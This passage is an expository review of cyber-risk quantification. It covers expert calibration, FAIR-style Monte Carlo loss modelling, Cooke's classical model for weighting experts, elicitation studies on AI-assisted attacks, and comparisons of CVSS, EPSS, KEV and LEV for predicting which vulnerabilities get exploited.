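Cybersecurity agencies write in the same style. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses the British intelligence scale, on which a "realistic possibility" is a chance of 40% to just under 50%. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, NCSC judged there was a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not keep up. The scale removes Kent's problem, but a testable forecast also needs a defined event, and this one doesn't specify which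 systems or how anyone would measure their vulnerability. Two people could disagree at the end of 2027 about whether it had come true.

### Learning to give honest ranges

When beginners are asked for ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answers, they usually make the ranges too narrow, and far more than one answer in ten falls outside them. Hubbard and Seiersen therefore give experts calibration training before asking them about security.

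Trainees give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answers to factual questions, such as the length of a river or the year of an invention, and then see the answers. In one exercise, they choose between winning $1,000 if the true value lies inside their range and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times out of ten. Someone who prefers the wheel is less than 90% confident in the range and should widen it until the two bets look equally good. Trainees also check each limit separately, asking whether they are 95% sure that the true value is above the lower limit and 95% sure that it is below the upper one.

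A ten-question test can expose only gross overconfidence. A perfectly calibrated person would get eight or fewer answers inside the ranges about a quarter of the time, but five or fewer only about once in 600 tests. Hubbard reports that most people become calibrated, or nearly so, after about half a day of training. His firm sells the training, so independent tests would be better evidence. People also train on general-knowledge questions with immediate feedback, and they have neither advantage when forecasting a break-in.

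### A simulated year of losses

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes FAIR as the most mature attempt to bring insurance-style calculation to cyber risk. Analysts using FAIR estimate how often attackers will try, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much a success will cost. In FAIR, "vulnerability" means the likelihood that an attempt succeeds, which is not how CVSS uses the word. Instead of estimating the first two quantities separately, analysts can also directly estimate how often losses will occur.

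Suppose an expert says the chance of a costly break-in to the file-sharing server this year is most likely 20%, but could be as low as 10% or as high as 60%. The expert is 90% sure that the break-in would cost between $100,000 and $2 million. To keep the example simple, suppose also that the company suffers at most one such break-in a year.

A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which means that it plays out the year many times with random draws:

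1. Draw a yearly chance from the expert's first range, say 23%.
2. Draw a random number from 0 to 100. If it is below 23, there is a break-in. If not, the year's loss is zero.
3. If there is a break-in, draw its cost from the second range, say $410,000.
4. Repeat for 100,000 simulated years and count how many lost more than each amount.

Each range needs a shape, which determines how often the computer draws each value. For the yearly chance, a common choice is the PERT distribution, whose average is the lowest value plus four times the most likely value plus the highest, all divided by six. Here that gives (10 + 80 + 60) / 6 = 25%. For the cost, Hubbard and Seiersen use a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of large losses. The median cost is $447,000, but the tail raises the average to $677,000. Multiplying that average by 25% gives an expected loss of about $169,000 a year.

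The more useful result is the loss curve, which gives the chance of losing more than any given amount. The middle column below shows points on this curve. For the last column, the expert has widened the 90% range for the cost to $50,000–$4 million.

| Loss during the year | Cost range $100,000 to $2 million | Cost range $50,000 to $4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Over $500,000 | 11.3% | 11.7% |
| Over $1 million | 4.7% | 6.8% |
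| Over $2 million | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Over $5 million | 0.10% | 0.87% |
| Over $10 million | 0.008% | 0.25% |
| Expected loss | $169,000 | $271,000 |

The median loss from a break-in is $447,000 in both columns, because halving the lower limit and doubling the upper one leaves it unchanged. But the wider range raises the expected loss by 60% and makes a loss of more than $5 million almost nine times as likely. The frequency range matters less in this example. Raising the highest plausible chance from 60% to 90% lifts the average chance from 25% to 30%, which increases every figure in the middle column by a fifth.

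Hubbard and Seiersen propose replacing the risk matrix with this kind of model, and have managers draw a second curve showing the losses they would accept. If the directors will tolerate a 5% chance of losing more than $1 million, the server passes with the first cost range and fails with the second, though an expert could easily hesitate between the two.

The expert's hesitation between the two ranges matters for some decisions but not others. A $20,000 repair that would remove most of the risk is worth buying under either range. But an insurer pricing cover for losses above $5 million would expect a claim about once in 1,000 years under one range and once in 115 years under the other. Those estimates also depend heavily on the lognormal shape, which the expert didn't choose, because a 90% range leaves a 5% chance of a cost above the upper limit and doesn't specify how far above.

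### Cooke's test for experts

If two analysts each give one of those cost ranges, the company needs a reason to prefer one or a way to combine them. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method for this, which he called the classical model and set out in full in 1991. Experts answer test questions from their own field alongside the real ones, and how well they do on the test questions determines how much weight their other answers get.

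The test questions must have answers that the person running the study knows but the experts don't. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator wrote test questions about past changes in food prices, then asked the experts about future ones. A cyber panel might estimate how many of last year's critical vulnerabilities entered CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws within 90 days.

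For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. With 20 questions, the bands would ideally contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers.

If the true values fall 4, 6, 6 and 4 across the bands, the expert's 90% ranges have missed eight times instead of the expected two. To measure the mismatch, Cooke multiplies the observed share in each band by the natural logarithm of the observed share divided by the expected share, then adds up the results.

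- Each outer band: 0.20 × ln(0.20 / 0.05) = 0.277
- Each inner band: 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.45) = −0.122
- Sum over all four bands: 0.311
- Test statistic: 2 × 20 questions × 0.311 = 12.45

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Statisticians read it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives about 0.006 for a statistic of 12.45. Other results with 20 questions show how the score behaves:

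| True values in the four bands | Misses by the 90% ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 | 0.006 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The last expert never missed but still lost marks, because 90% ranges that always contain the truth are too wide. The score also depends on the number of questions. An expert with the same 40% miss rate on ten questions would score 0.10 instead of 0.006, because a shorter test gives weaker evidence of overconfidence.

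An expert can score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score, which is higher when the expert's probability is more concentrated. Suppose the answer could lie anywhere from 0 to 100. An expert whose three values are 40, 50 and 60 gets an information score of 1.15, while one who gives 10, 50 and 90 gets 0.04.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains that anyone whose calibration is below a chosen cutoff gets no weight. For example, if one expert has a calibration score of 0.62 and an information score of 0.9, and a more confident colleague has scores of 0.006 and 1.8, their products are 0.558 and 0.011, so the first expert gets 98% of the weight. Calibration scores vary far more than information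 scores, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving precise estimates.

### Whether the weights help

Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions, for both calibration and information. It also raises two objections to early comparisons between Cooke's weights and a simple average of the experts. The researchers judged the results by Cooke's own measure, calibration times information, and they tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, so the weights would be expected to do well.

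Abigail Colson and Cooke dealt with the second objection in a 2017 paper, "Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment". They repeatedly split the test questions in each of 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, using 80% to set the experts' weights and the rest to score the combined forecast. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that favourable would occur about one time in a thousand.

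The advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, forecasts with Cooke's weights scored only about three-quarters as high on calibration as equally weighted ones, but they were about twice as informative, and the combined measure multiplies the two scores. The first objection still has force, because a company that mainly fears an unexpected $5 million loss might reasonably prefer the equally weighted forecast, whose ranges are wider but better calibrated.

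The decision analyst Robert Clemen had earlier tested Cooke's weights by leaving out one question at a time, and found no reliable advantage. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased, because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who did worst on it. Colson and Cooke's larger study is better evidence, though Cooke invented the method it tests.

The calibration score also assumes that the test questions are independent. If six of the twenty are about ransomware in the same year, one wrong belief about that year could cause six misses, and the expert would look more overconfident than the evidence warrants. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

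### Asking experts about attacks

Studies of cybersecurity experts have used only parts of this approach. Miller, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Modelling cyber-security experts' decision making processes using aggregation operators*, worked with 39 experts chosen by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The experts ranked ten attacks by how hard they would be to complete unnoticed, and rated the 26 security components an attacker would have to get past, such as firewalls and antivirus software. A search program then found weights for combining the experts' ratings of details to reproduce their overall ratings. Like NIST's test of CVSS, the study compared its results with expert opinion, not with the outcomes of real attacks.

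In *Exploring how Component Factors and their Uncertainty Affect Judgements of Risk*, Ellerby, McCulloch and colleagues let 38 experts from GCHQ's security arm express doubt. Each expert marked an interval on a line from 0 ("very easy") to 100 ("very hard") instead of choosing a category or a point, and a wider interval meant less certainty. In their slides on the study, Ellerby and colleagues argue that forcing experts to give a single answer turns uncertainty into error. CVSS does this whenever an analyst who is torn between Low and High complexity has to pick one.

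The widths of the intervals were informative. Experts rated an attack as harder when they were unsure how mature the technology was, although the attack's inherent difficulty had five times the effect. The component's complexity, which experts had earlier expected to matter, had no consistent effect. The intervals record experts' doubt, but the scale has no unit, so nobody can check whether an interval of 60 to 80 contained the true difficulty.

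Recent work on AI-assisted attacks uses probabilities and money. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot by SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk. Forecasters had estimated that a criminal group without AI had a 25% chance of creating working malware for an attack on a large company. A panel of experts then estimated the group's chance if it had an AI model that could solve each of a series of increasingly difficult hacking exercises. Their estimates were 30% to 35% for the models available at the time and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest exercises. Seven experts answered every question, and their opinions differed widely. Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

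A larger SaferAI study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), built nine models of attacks, each combining the number of attackers, each attacker's yearly attempts, the chance of success and the damage. The researchers invited 43 experts to estimate how AI would change these factors for ransomware attacks on small firms, and nine agreed. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They discussed their answers in a session led by superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments like those Philip Tetlock ran), then revised them. A Monte Carlo simulation combined the results.

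The experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, so some experts apparently paid little attention to how unusual their views were. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for attacks without AI, and seems to have overlooked it.

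For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used an AI model in place of the human experts. On the ransomware model, which both the AI and the human experts assessed, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. After the simulation multiplied the probabilities and quantities together, the AI and human estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and this difference is a good reason to follow that advice.

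The simulation gave every human expert equal weight, so their records on test questions did not affect the result. Hubbard and Seiersen demand that experts state their judgement as probabilities and ranges, and that someone test them. The study therefore meets the first demand better than the second.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* comes closer to offering a testable forecast. In a small pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters estimated the chance that at least one worm, a self-spreading program, would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI had made the necessary attack code widely available. The forecast specifies an amount and a year, but such worms are rare, so a year without one would be compatible with a forecast of either 5% or 15%.

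### Rare losses and missing records

This view is weakest for events like the worm. Experts learn to judge probabilities when they get quick and frequent feedback, but an organisation may never experience the losses that would matter most to it.

In the file-sharing example, the two cost ranges imply chances of 0.10% and 0.87% of losing more than $5 million in a year. A company's chance of going a century without such a loss is about 90% if the first, narrower range is right and 42% if the second is. A hundred years without such a loss would therefore be only about twice as likely under the narrower range, and no company's software stays the same for even ten years.

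Pooling records would help a great deal, because among 1,000 similar companies the narrower range predicts about one loss above $5 million a year and the wider one about nine. Insurers estimate the risk of house fires this way. But the companies would have to be alike in the ways that affect their losses, and to report those losses honestly.

Attacks often go unreported. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers publish little and mostly mention their successes, while victims can disclose only the attacks they detect and may keep quiet to protect their reputations. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where participants noted that estimates of damage vary widely between sources, which makes it hard to test a model against past events.

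Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme reviewed the statistical evidence on cyber losses in "SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk" (2021). They found that researchers disagreed even about whether data breaches were becoming more frequent. Simple comparisons could also mislead, since some showed that organisations that spent more on security suffered more break-ins. This is probably because attractive targets buy more protection and also draw more attacks. Studies that accounted for threat and exposure found that better security did reduce break-ins. An expert who wants to base a range on past losses therefore has some evidence, but needs to know how each dataset was compiled.

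Test questions only partly make up for the missing feedback. A panel can be tested on how many flaws attackers exploited last quarter, because there are records to check. But an expert may be well calibrated about such routine events and still have no idea how much a week without a hospital's computers would cost. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because if an expert's 90% ranges miss 40% of the time on familiar subjects, there is little reason to trust them on unfamiliar ones.

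Another remedy is to break a rare event into steps that happen more often, as FAIR and the SaferAI models do. Criminal groups may seldom cripple a hospital, but they often steal passwords or get past antivirus software, so experts have more experience to draw on. But small errors multiply. If an attack has four steps and an expert gives each a 50% chance of success when the true figure is 60%, the estimate for the whole attack is 6% instead of 13%. The steps may also depend on one another, because a group that is good at one is probably good at the rest. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related, and that most current models treat them all as independent.

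Experiments can replace some of the guesswork. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of how much access to AI helps less skilled attackers, in which 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. A trial like this can check an expert's estimate of a single step of an attack, but it can't show how many criminals will try or what a successful attack will cost.

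Hubbard and Seiersen can fairly reply that none of this favours a CVSS score. A company that spends money on one server rather than another is already acting on some belief about likelihood and loss, and writing that belief down at least lets others challenge it. This argument is strong for a decision about one important system but much weaker for the daily list of new vulnerabilities, because careful elicitation is slow and more than 300 new CVEs appear every day. In the SaferAI study, a single attack model required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, in a process that takes weeks or months.

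## The view that scores should be learned from recorded attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a statistical model to give every published CVE a new probability of being exploited each day, which a panel of experts would not have time to do. Its developers choose facts that might help to predict an attack, such as whether anyone has published code for it, and use records of past attacks to work out how much weight to give each one.

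### High scores and recorded attacks

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that much of the web used to encrypt its traffic. An attacker could send a malformed request and get back up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or the server's secret key. Within days someone had used it to steal about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. The NVD gave Heartbleed a medium score of 5.0 under CVSS version 2.

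The scorer who rated Heartbleed under CVSS version 2 followed the rules. Version 2 reserved "complete" loss of secrecy for flaws that exposed everything on a system. Heartbleed exposed only what happened to be in memory, so "partial" was the correct rating. Version 3 lets scorers choose "High" when the leaked data is sensitive enough, which gives Heartbleed a score of 7.5, so part of the problem was how version 2 measured severity. In any case, one flaw is weak evidence about a whole scoring system.

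Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci of the University of Trento looked for a general pattern linking CVSS scores to attacks. Their 2014 paper, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, used the method that linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. Doctors had compared how many people smoked among lung cancer patients and among similar people without cancer. Allodi and Massacci compared how many vulnerabilities had high CVSS scores among those with recorded attacks and among similar ones without.

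*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013), an earlier version of the work, describes the matching. The cases were 1,277 vulnerabilities that the security company Symantec had seen in attacks. Comparing them with everything else in the NVD could mislead, because Symantec might not look for attacks on old or obscure software. Allodi and Massacci therefore considered matching by year, by software and by the three kinds of damage. For their main result, they drew random samples from the NVD with the same mix of damage ratings as the attacked vulnerabilities, checked how many vulnerabilities in each sample appeared in Symantec's records, and repeated this 400 times.

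| CVSS version 2 score | Flaws in a typical sample | Seen in attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or above | 960 | 48 | 5.0% |
| Below 6 | 289 | 4 | 1.4% |
| All | 1,249 | 52 | 4.2% |

In this sample, 4.2% of all flaws had been attacked, compared with 5.0% of those that scored 6 or above. The 2014 article concluded that fixing a flaw merely because it has a high CVSS score is equivalent to choosing at random. Published exploit code was a better guide, and the best was a flaw's presence in the exploit kits that criminals sell one another. In the 2013 data, Symantec had seen attacks on 76% of the flaws in those kits.

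"Equivalent to choosing at random" is too harsh, because the damage ratings make up a large part of the CVSS score. The other part, ease of attack, hardly varied between flaws, so matching on damage removed most of the differences the score could have shown. In the unmatched data, Symantec had seen attacks on 8.7% of the flaws that scored 9 or above, compared with 2.6% of all flaws. Some of that gap may come from which software Symantec watches, but flaws with the highest scores do seem more likely to be attacked. A score of 9 or above is still a poor basis for deciding what to patch, since more than nine in ten of those flaws had no recorded attack and about half of the attacked flaws scored below 9.

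### How EPSS produces a probability

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, presented a model simple enough for a spreadsheet. Later versions are much larger. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, explain how version 3 works:

1. **Inputs.** The system collects 1,477 facts about each vulnerability. They include its vendor, its age, words in its description, the number of references in its CVE entry, mentions on Twitter, and whether exploit code is available on three well-known sites. The answers to the CVSS questions are also inputs, though the CVSS score is not.
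2. **Attack records.** Four organisations, Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise, run networks of sensors, including decoy machines known as honeypots. For every vulnerability and every day, EPSS records a 1 if any of them saw an attempted attack and a 0 if none did.
3. **Training.** A program searches a year of these records for combinations of facts that tend to come before a 1.
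4. **Scoring.** Each day the model takes the latest facts about every CVE and produces the probability of at least one recorded attempt in the next 30 days.

These records serve as the training labels, and they include attempts that failed or were made against targets that never had the flaw. Between July 2016 and December 2022 the sensors recorded attempts against 12,243 vulnerabilities, or 6.4% of all those published.

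Version 1 used logistic regression, in which each fact raises or lowers a total by a fixed number of points. The probability is then 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). Suppose a flaw starts with a total of −4, which gives a probability of 1.8%. If published exploit code adds 1.5, the total becomes −2.5 and the probability 7.6%. If the attack also working remotely adds 1.2, the total becomes −1.3 and the probability 21%.

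In that model, exploit code adds 1.5 points regardless of the flaw's other features. Versions 2 and 3 use gradient-boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each new tree is trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees' outputs are added to get the total. Because a tree checks several conditions in turn, it can add a lot for exploit code when the attack works over the internet and almost nothing when the attacker needs physical access to the machine.

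Jacobs's company, Empirical Security, now generates the EPSS scores that FIRST publishes. The company's *Introducing EPSS v4* and *EPSS V5 Is Here* describe the two latest versions but don't name the exact type of model.

| Version | Year | Model | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | Logistic regression, 16 inputs | Forecast covered the first year after disclosure |
| 2 | 2022 | Gradient-boosted trees, 1,164 inputs | Forecast now covered the next 30 days |
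| 3 | 2023 | Gradient-boosted trees, 1,477 inputs | More attack records and more detailed inputs |
| 4 | 2025 | Machine learning, type not announced | Attack records now included malware and detections on individual computers |
| 5 | 2026 | Machine learning, type not announced | Better recognition of exploit code and better calibration |

EPSS scores change as new information becomes available. Hellsten and colleagues cite an analysis in which the scores of 677 vulnerabilities changed on an average day, and rises were more than three times as common as falls. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) warns that updates to the model can also make scores jump.

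An EPSS score of 5% for the file-sharing flaw would be a forecast of a 5% chance that sensors somewhere in the world will record an attempt to exploit it within 30 days. It would not be the chance that attackers will try the flaw on a particular company, let alone succeed. Jacobs and colleagues suggest combining scores to find the probability that attackers will exploit at least one of a machine's flaws. For ten independent flaws at 5% each, the result is about 40%, but this is still the chance of an attempt against anyone. A company that wants to simulate its own losses, as Hubbard and Seiersen recommend, has to estimate how that chance relates to the chance of a break-in on its own network.

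### Coverage and efficiency

The developers of EPSS judge a patching rule by two measures. Coverage is the share of attacked flaws that the rule tells a team to fix. Efficiency is the share of fixed flaws that attackers used. If attackers use 100 flaws and a team fixes 200, including 40 of those 100, coverage is 40% and efficiency is 20%. Fixing every flaw would raise coverage to 100% but make efficiency very low.

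Jacobs and colleagues compared rules that each selected about 28,000 of the 192,035 published vulnerabilities, or 15%. That is close to the 15.5% of open flaws that companies in one study fixed in a typical month. They made the forecasts on 1 December 2022 and checked them against attempts recorded over the next 30 days. The last column and the row for a random choice follow from their figures:

| Rule | Coverage | Efficiency | Attacked flaws among the 28,000 |
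|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15% | 4% | 1,100 |
| CVSS version 3 Base score of 9.1 or more | 33.5% | 6.1% | 1,700 |
| EPSS version 2 score of 3.7% or more | 69.9% | 18.5% | 5,200 |
| Highest EPSS version 3 scores | 90.4% | 24.1% | 6,700 |

For the same work, a team using EPSS version 3 would fix about four times as many attacked flaws as a team using CVSS.

The figures in the CVSS row are not quite consistent. Attackers used almost 8,000 flaws that month, so 1,700 would be about 22% of them, not 33.5%. Jacobs and colleagues may have left out older flaws that have no version 3 score. With either percentage, CVSS does better than a random choice and EPSS does much better than CVSS.

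Many organisations fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or above. In the same test, this rule covered 82.1% of attacked flaws but required about 110,000 fixes. EPSS version 3 achieved the same coverage with just under 14,000. Empirical Security reported a similar result for version 4, which required fixing 6% of all scored CVEs instead of 50.7%.

The probabilities were also fairly accurate. When Jacobs and colleagues grouped flaws by predicted probability, the share attacked in each group was close to the prediction. They also report a Brier score of 0.0162, which they call very low. This score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for none). Because attacks are rare, even a poor forecaster would get a low score, so a better test is to compare EPSS with a forecast that gives every flaw the same 4% chance. That forecast would score about 0.039,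 and the EPSS score is less than half that.

### Comparisons by outsiders

Those tests all came from the people who build EPSS. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. They scored 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities from April to July 2024 with CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, a model that learns from the text of vulnerability descriptions. Only five vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four systems.

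Thirteen of the 600 flaws were in KEV, CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Twelve of them had CVSS scores of 7.0 or more. Nine had EPSS scores below 10%, and another three had no EPSS score yet. This is not clear evidence that CVSS did better, because more than half of all 600 flaws also scored 7.0 or above on CVSS, and a rule that flags most of the list will include most of the attacked flaws.

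Koscinski and colleagues then checked all 1,226 vulnerabilities in KEV at the time. Only 19.9% had an EPSS score of 50% or more in any monthly reading before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no score. They conclude that EPSS often fails to warn of attacks in advance.

A well-calibrated model could produce the same result. Suppose it gives 1,000 flaws a 2% chance of attack and another 10 an 80% chance, and all these probabilities are right. Attackers will use about 20 of the first group and 8 of the second, so only 8 of the 28 attacked flaws, or 29%, will have scored above 50%. The test also took only one reading, at the start of each month, so it would miss any flaw that researchers disclosed and CISA listed within the same month. Many of the readings came from the weaker versions 1 and 2.

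The criticism is partly fair, because a team that waits for a score of 50% before acting will be too late for most of the flaws in KEV. In the test of version 3 on data from December 2022, the threshold that covered 82% of attacked flaws was 8.8%, so a team that wants high coverage has to act on scores low enough to seem safe.

KEV also differs from the record EPSS is trained on. CISA requires reliable evidence of an attack, and lists only flaws that matter to the US government or to critical infrastructure and that have a fix or a workaround. The EPSS sensors count any attempt. Jacobs and colleagues found that fixing everything in KEV would have covered only 5.9% of the flaws their sensors detected under attack in December 2022. Whether that is a failing of KEV depends on how many of the other attempts were dangerous, which neither record shows.

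In the most recent comparison, which moved away from office software, Hellsten and colleagues rebuilt the network that attackers broke into when they cut power to parts of Ukraine in 2015. They scored its vulnerabilities with CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and IronMiner, a model that the defence company Lockheed Martin trained to predict which flaws appear in KEV. The four systems gave widely different results.

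EPSS gave the equipment in the power network very low scores. Hellsten and colleagues say this is because criminals can't easily make money from a substation, but the attackers of 2015 were not after money. Jacobs and colleagues write that their sensors are poorly placed to detect attacks on industrial equipment, which would also produce low scores. A grid operator can't tell from a low score whether attackers are uninterested or the sensors miss the attacks.

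### Estimating which flaws attackers have already used

If KEV is incomplete, EPSS scores might help to show how much is missing. Peter Mell and Jonathan Spring, who had tested the CVSS equation together, proposed a way to do this in May 2025. Spring had by then moved to CISA. In *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, Mell and Spring (2025) take a flaw's past EPSS scores, one for each 30-day window since its first score, and calculate the chance that at least one window contained an attack:

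LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the EPSS score at the start of a window. If the file-sharing flaw had scores of 5%, 16% and 8% in three successive windows, its LEV would be 1 − (0.95 × 0.84 × 0.92), or about 27%. Small monthly chances can produce a high LEV over many windows. A flaw in SupportCandy, an add-on for the website software WordPress, had an EPSS score of at most 16% in each of its 20 windows, but its LEV reached 70%.

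Mell and Spring treat the result as a lower bound. They argue that EPSS doesn't take past attacks into account, so its scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. (Version 3 does take some past attacks into account, because it uses a listing in KEV as an input.) But if a score is an average over used and unused flaws with similar features, it must be too high for the unused ones, and the formula needs the chance of a first attack on those.

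An extreme case shows how large the error can be. Suppose EPSS gives 100 similar flaws a score of 5% each, and attackers exploit only the same five every month. The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 5% of the group is exploited each month. But after 20 months the formula gives every flaw a LEV of 64%, which implies that 64 flaws have been exploited when only five have.

The published totals suggest that this happens to some extent. The formula implied that sensors had seen attacks on at least 39,925 of the 273,979 CVEs with scores in January 2025. Two years earlier, the EPSS partners had recorded attacks on 12,243. The true number is unlikely to have more than tripled in that time, though inaccurate scores from early versions of EPSS may explain part of the excess. For CVEs published since version 3 came out, the estimate is a more plausible 1.5%.

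Mell and Spring acknowledge that the margin of error is unknown and say that dependence between windows may be one source of error. They asked companies for attack data to test the formula. They also advise against using LEV in place of KEV, because even a list of every flaw with a LEV above 10% would have missed more than 40% of the flaws in KEV.

### The reply from CVSS's defenders

Allodi and Massacci accept that CVSS was not designed as a measure of risk. They were criticising rules that used it as one, such as a US federal protocol that told organisations to use Base scores when deciding what to fix first. Replying to this evidence that the Base score was never meant to predict attacks therefore does not answer their criticism.

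Defenders of CVSS can also point out that version 4.0 lets users add threat information. The studies by Jacobs and colleagues and by Koscinski and colleagues tested only Base scores, so they don't show how well version 4.0 would do with that information.

It would probably do better, but only to a limited extent. The answer describes current evidence, whereas EPSS forecasts the next 30 days. Threat information can also lower a score but never raise it, because a blank answer counts as the worst case. A flaw rated medium, as Heartbleed was, would stay medium however many criminal groups used it, although it could rise in the ranking as other flaws' scores fell.

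EPSS leaves out the damage an attack would do. Suppose two flaws have EPSS scores of 20% and 2%, and assume for simplicity that these match a company's own chances of a break-in through each flaw. If the first break-in would lose the company $5,000 and the second $1 million, the expected losses are $1,000 and $20,000, but a team that followed EPSS alone would fix the first flaw first. Many teams therefore use CVSS for severity and EPSS for likelihood, which is reasonable as long as they don't multiply the two numbers and call the result risk.

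### What the sensors miss

Most of the sensors behind EPSS recognise an attack by its signature, a pattern written in advance. If nobody has written a signature for a flaw, EPSS will record a 0 even when attackers are exploiting that flaw. The sensors also mostly watch connections from the internet. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of a flaw in the remote keys of certain cars, which their data would be unlikely to show because an attacker has to exploit it from nearby. Targeted attacks on a single organisation are hard to see for the same reasons.

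The same partners provide the records used to train and test the model. If all the sensors miss an attack, the test counts a low score as a correct forecast. The test therefore measures coverage only of attacks that these sensors can detect.

Missing signatures could also distort the weights. Published exploit code is the strongest group of inputs in version 3. Attackers can copy such code, but defenders can also use it to write signatures, so some of its apparent effect may come from better detection rather than more attacks. Jacobs and colleagues also can't separate attempts by criminals from those by security researchers, though they believe researchers account for only a small part.

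EPSS scores still depend on human judgement. A special interest group of more than 170 people advised on version 3. Its members agreed on the 30-day window because it suits companies' patching schedules, and someone had to decide that a failed attempt should count as exploitation. Version 4 added malware and detections on individual computers to the records, which changed the event that EPSS predicts.

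The developers also decided against using recent attacks on a flaw as an input. When they tried it, the model relied so heavily on past attacks that it gave very low scores to every flaw without one. This made it worse at warning of first attacks. The decision is sensible, but it depends on the developers' view that the score should give such warnings.

EPSS also uses analysts' CVSS answers as inputs, including the mistaken ones. For 73,327 older vulnerabilities that had only version 2 answers, the developers trained a separate model to predict the version 3 answers. In tests, it got all of a vulnerability's answers right 74.9% of the time. EPSS is less sensitive to such errors than the CVSS equation, because training reduces the weight of any input that doesn't help to predict attacks.

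Attackers can also react to the score. If defenders put off fixing flaws with low EPSS scores, those flaws become more attractive to attackers. Someone could also try to manipulate the inputs by posting fake exploit code or flooding social media with mentions of a harmless flaw. As of 2023, Jacobs and colleagues had seen no evidence of either. A CVSS score doesn't have this weakness because it depends on what the flaw does, which social media posts can't change.

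EPSS also depends on the CVE list. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 publicly known flaws that had a reserved identifier but no published CVE record. Some already had exploit code. EPSS can't score these flaws, and neither can any other tool that reads only the CVE list.

### Accuracy in a year of AI-assisted attacks

EPSS learns from recorded attacks, so its predictions should be least reliable when attackers change their methods quickly. Empirical Security reported that version 3 became slightly less accurate over its two years of use, even before the AI-assisted attacks of 2026.

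This year Anthropic recommended that security teams use EPSS to prepare for the many flaws that AI models such as its own Mythos were expected to find. Empirical Security (2026) said in a press release that it had trained EPSS version 5 partly "with the Mythos crisis in mind". In the company's test of both versions on the same data from May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, on a measure where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1.

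Version 3 had scored 0.779 in December 2022 on what appears to be the same measure, the area under a curve of efficiency against coverage. The later, lower score does not by itself show that prediction has become much harder, because the attack records have changed and the share of flaws under attack was about 4% in the earlier test and apparently 2.5% in the later one. Rarer events are harder to pick out, so even an equally good model would score lower.

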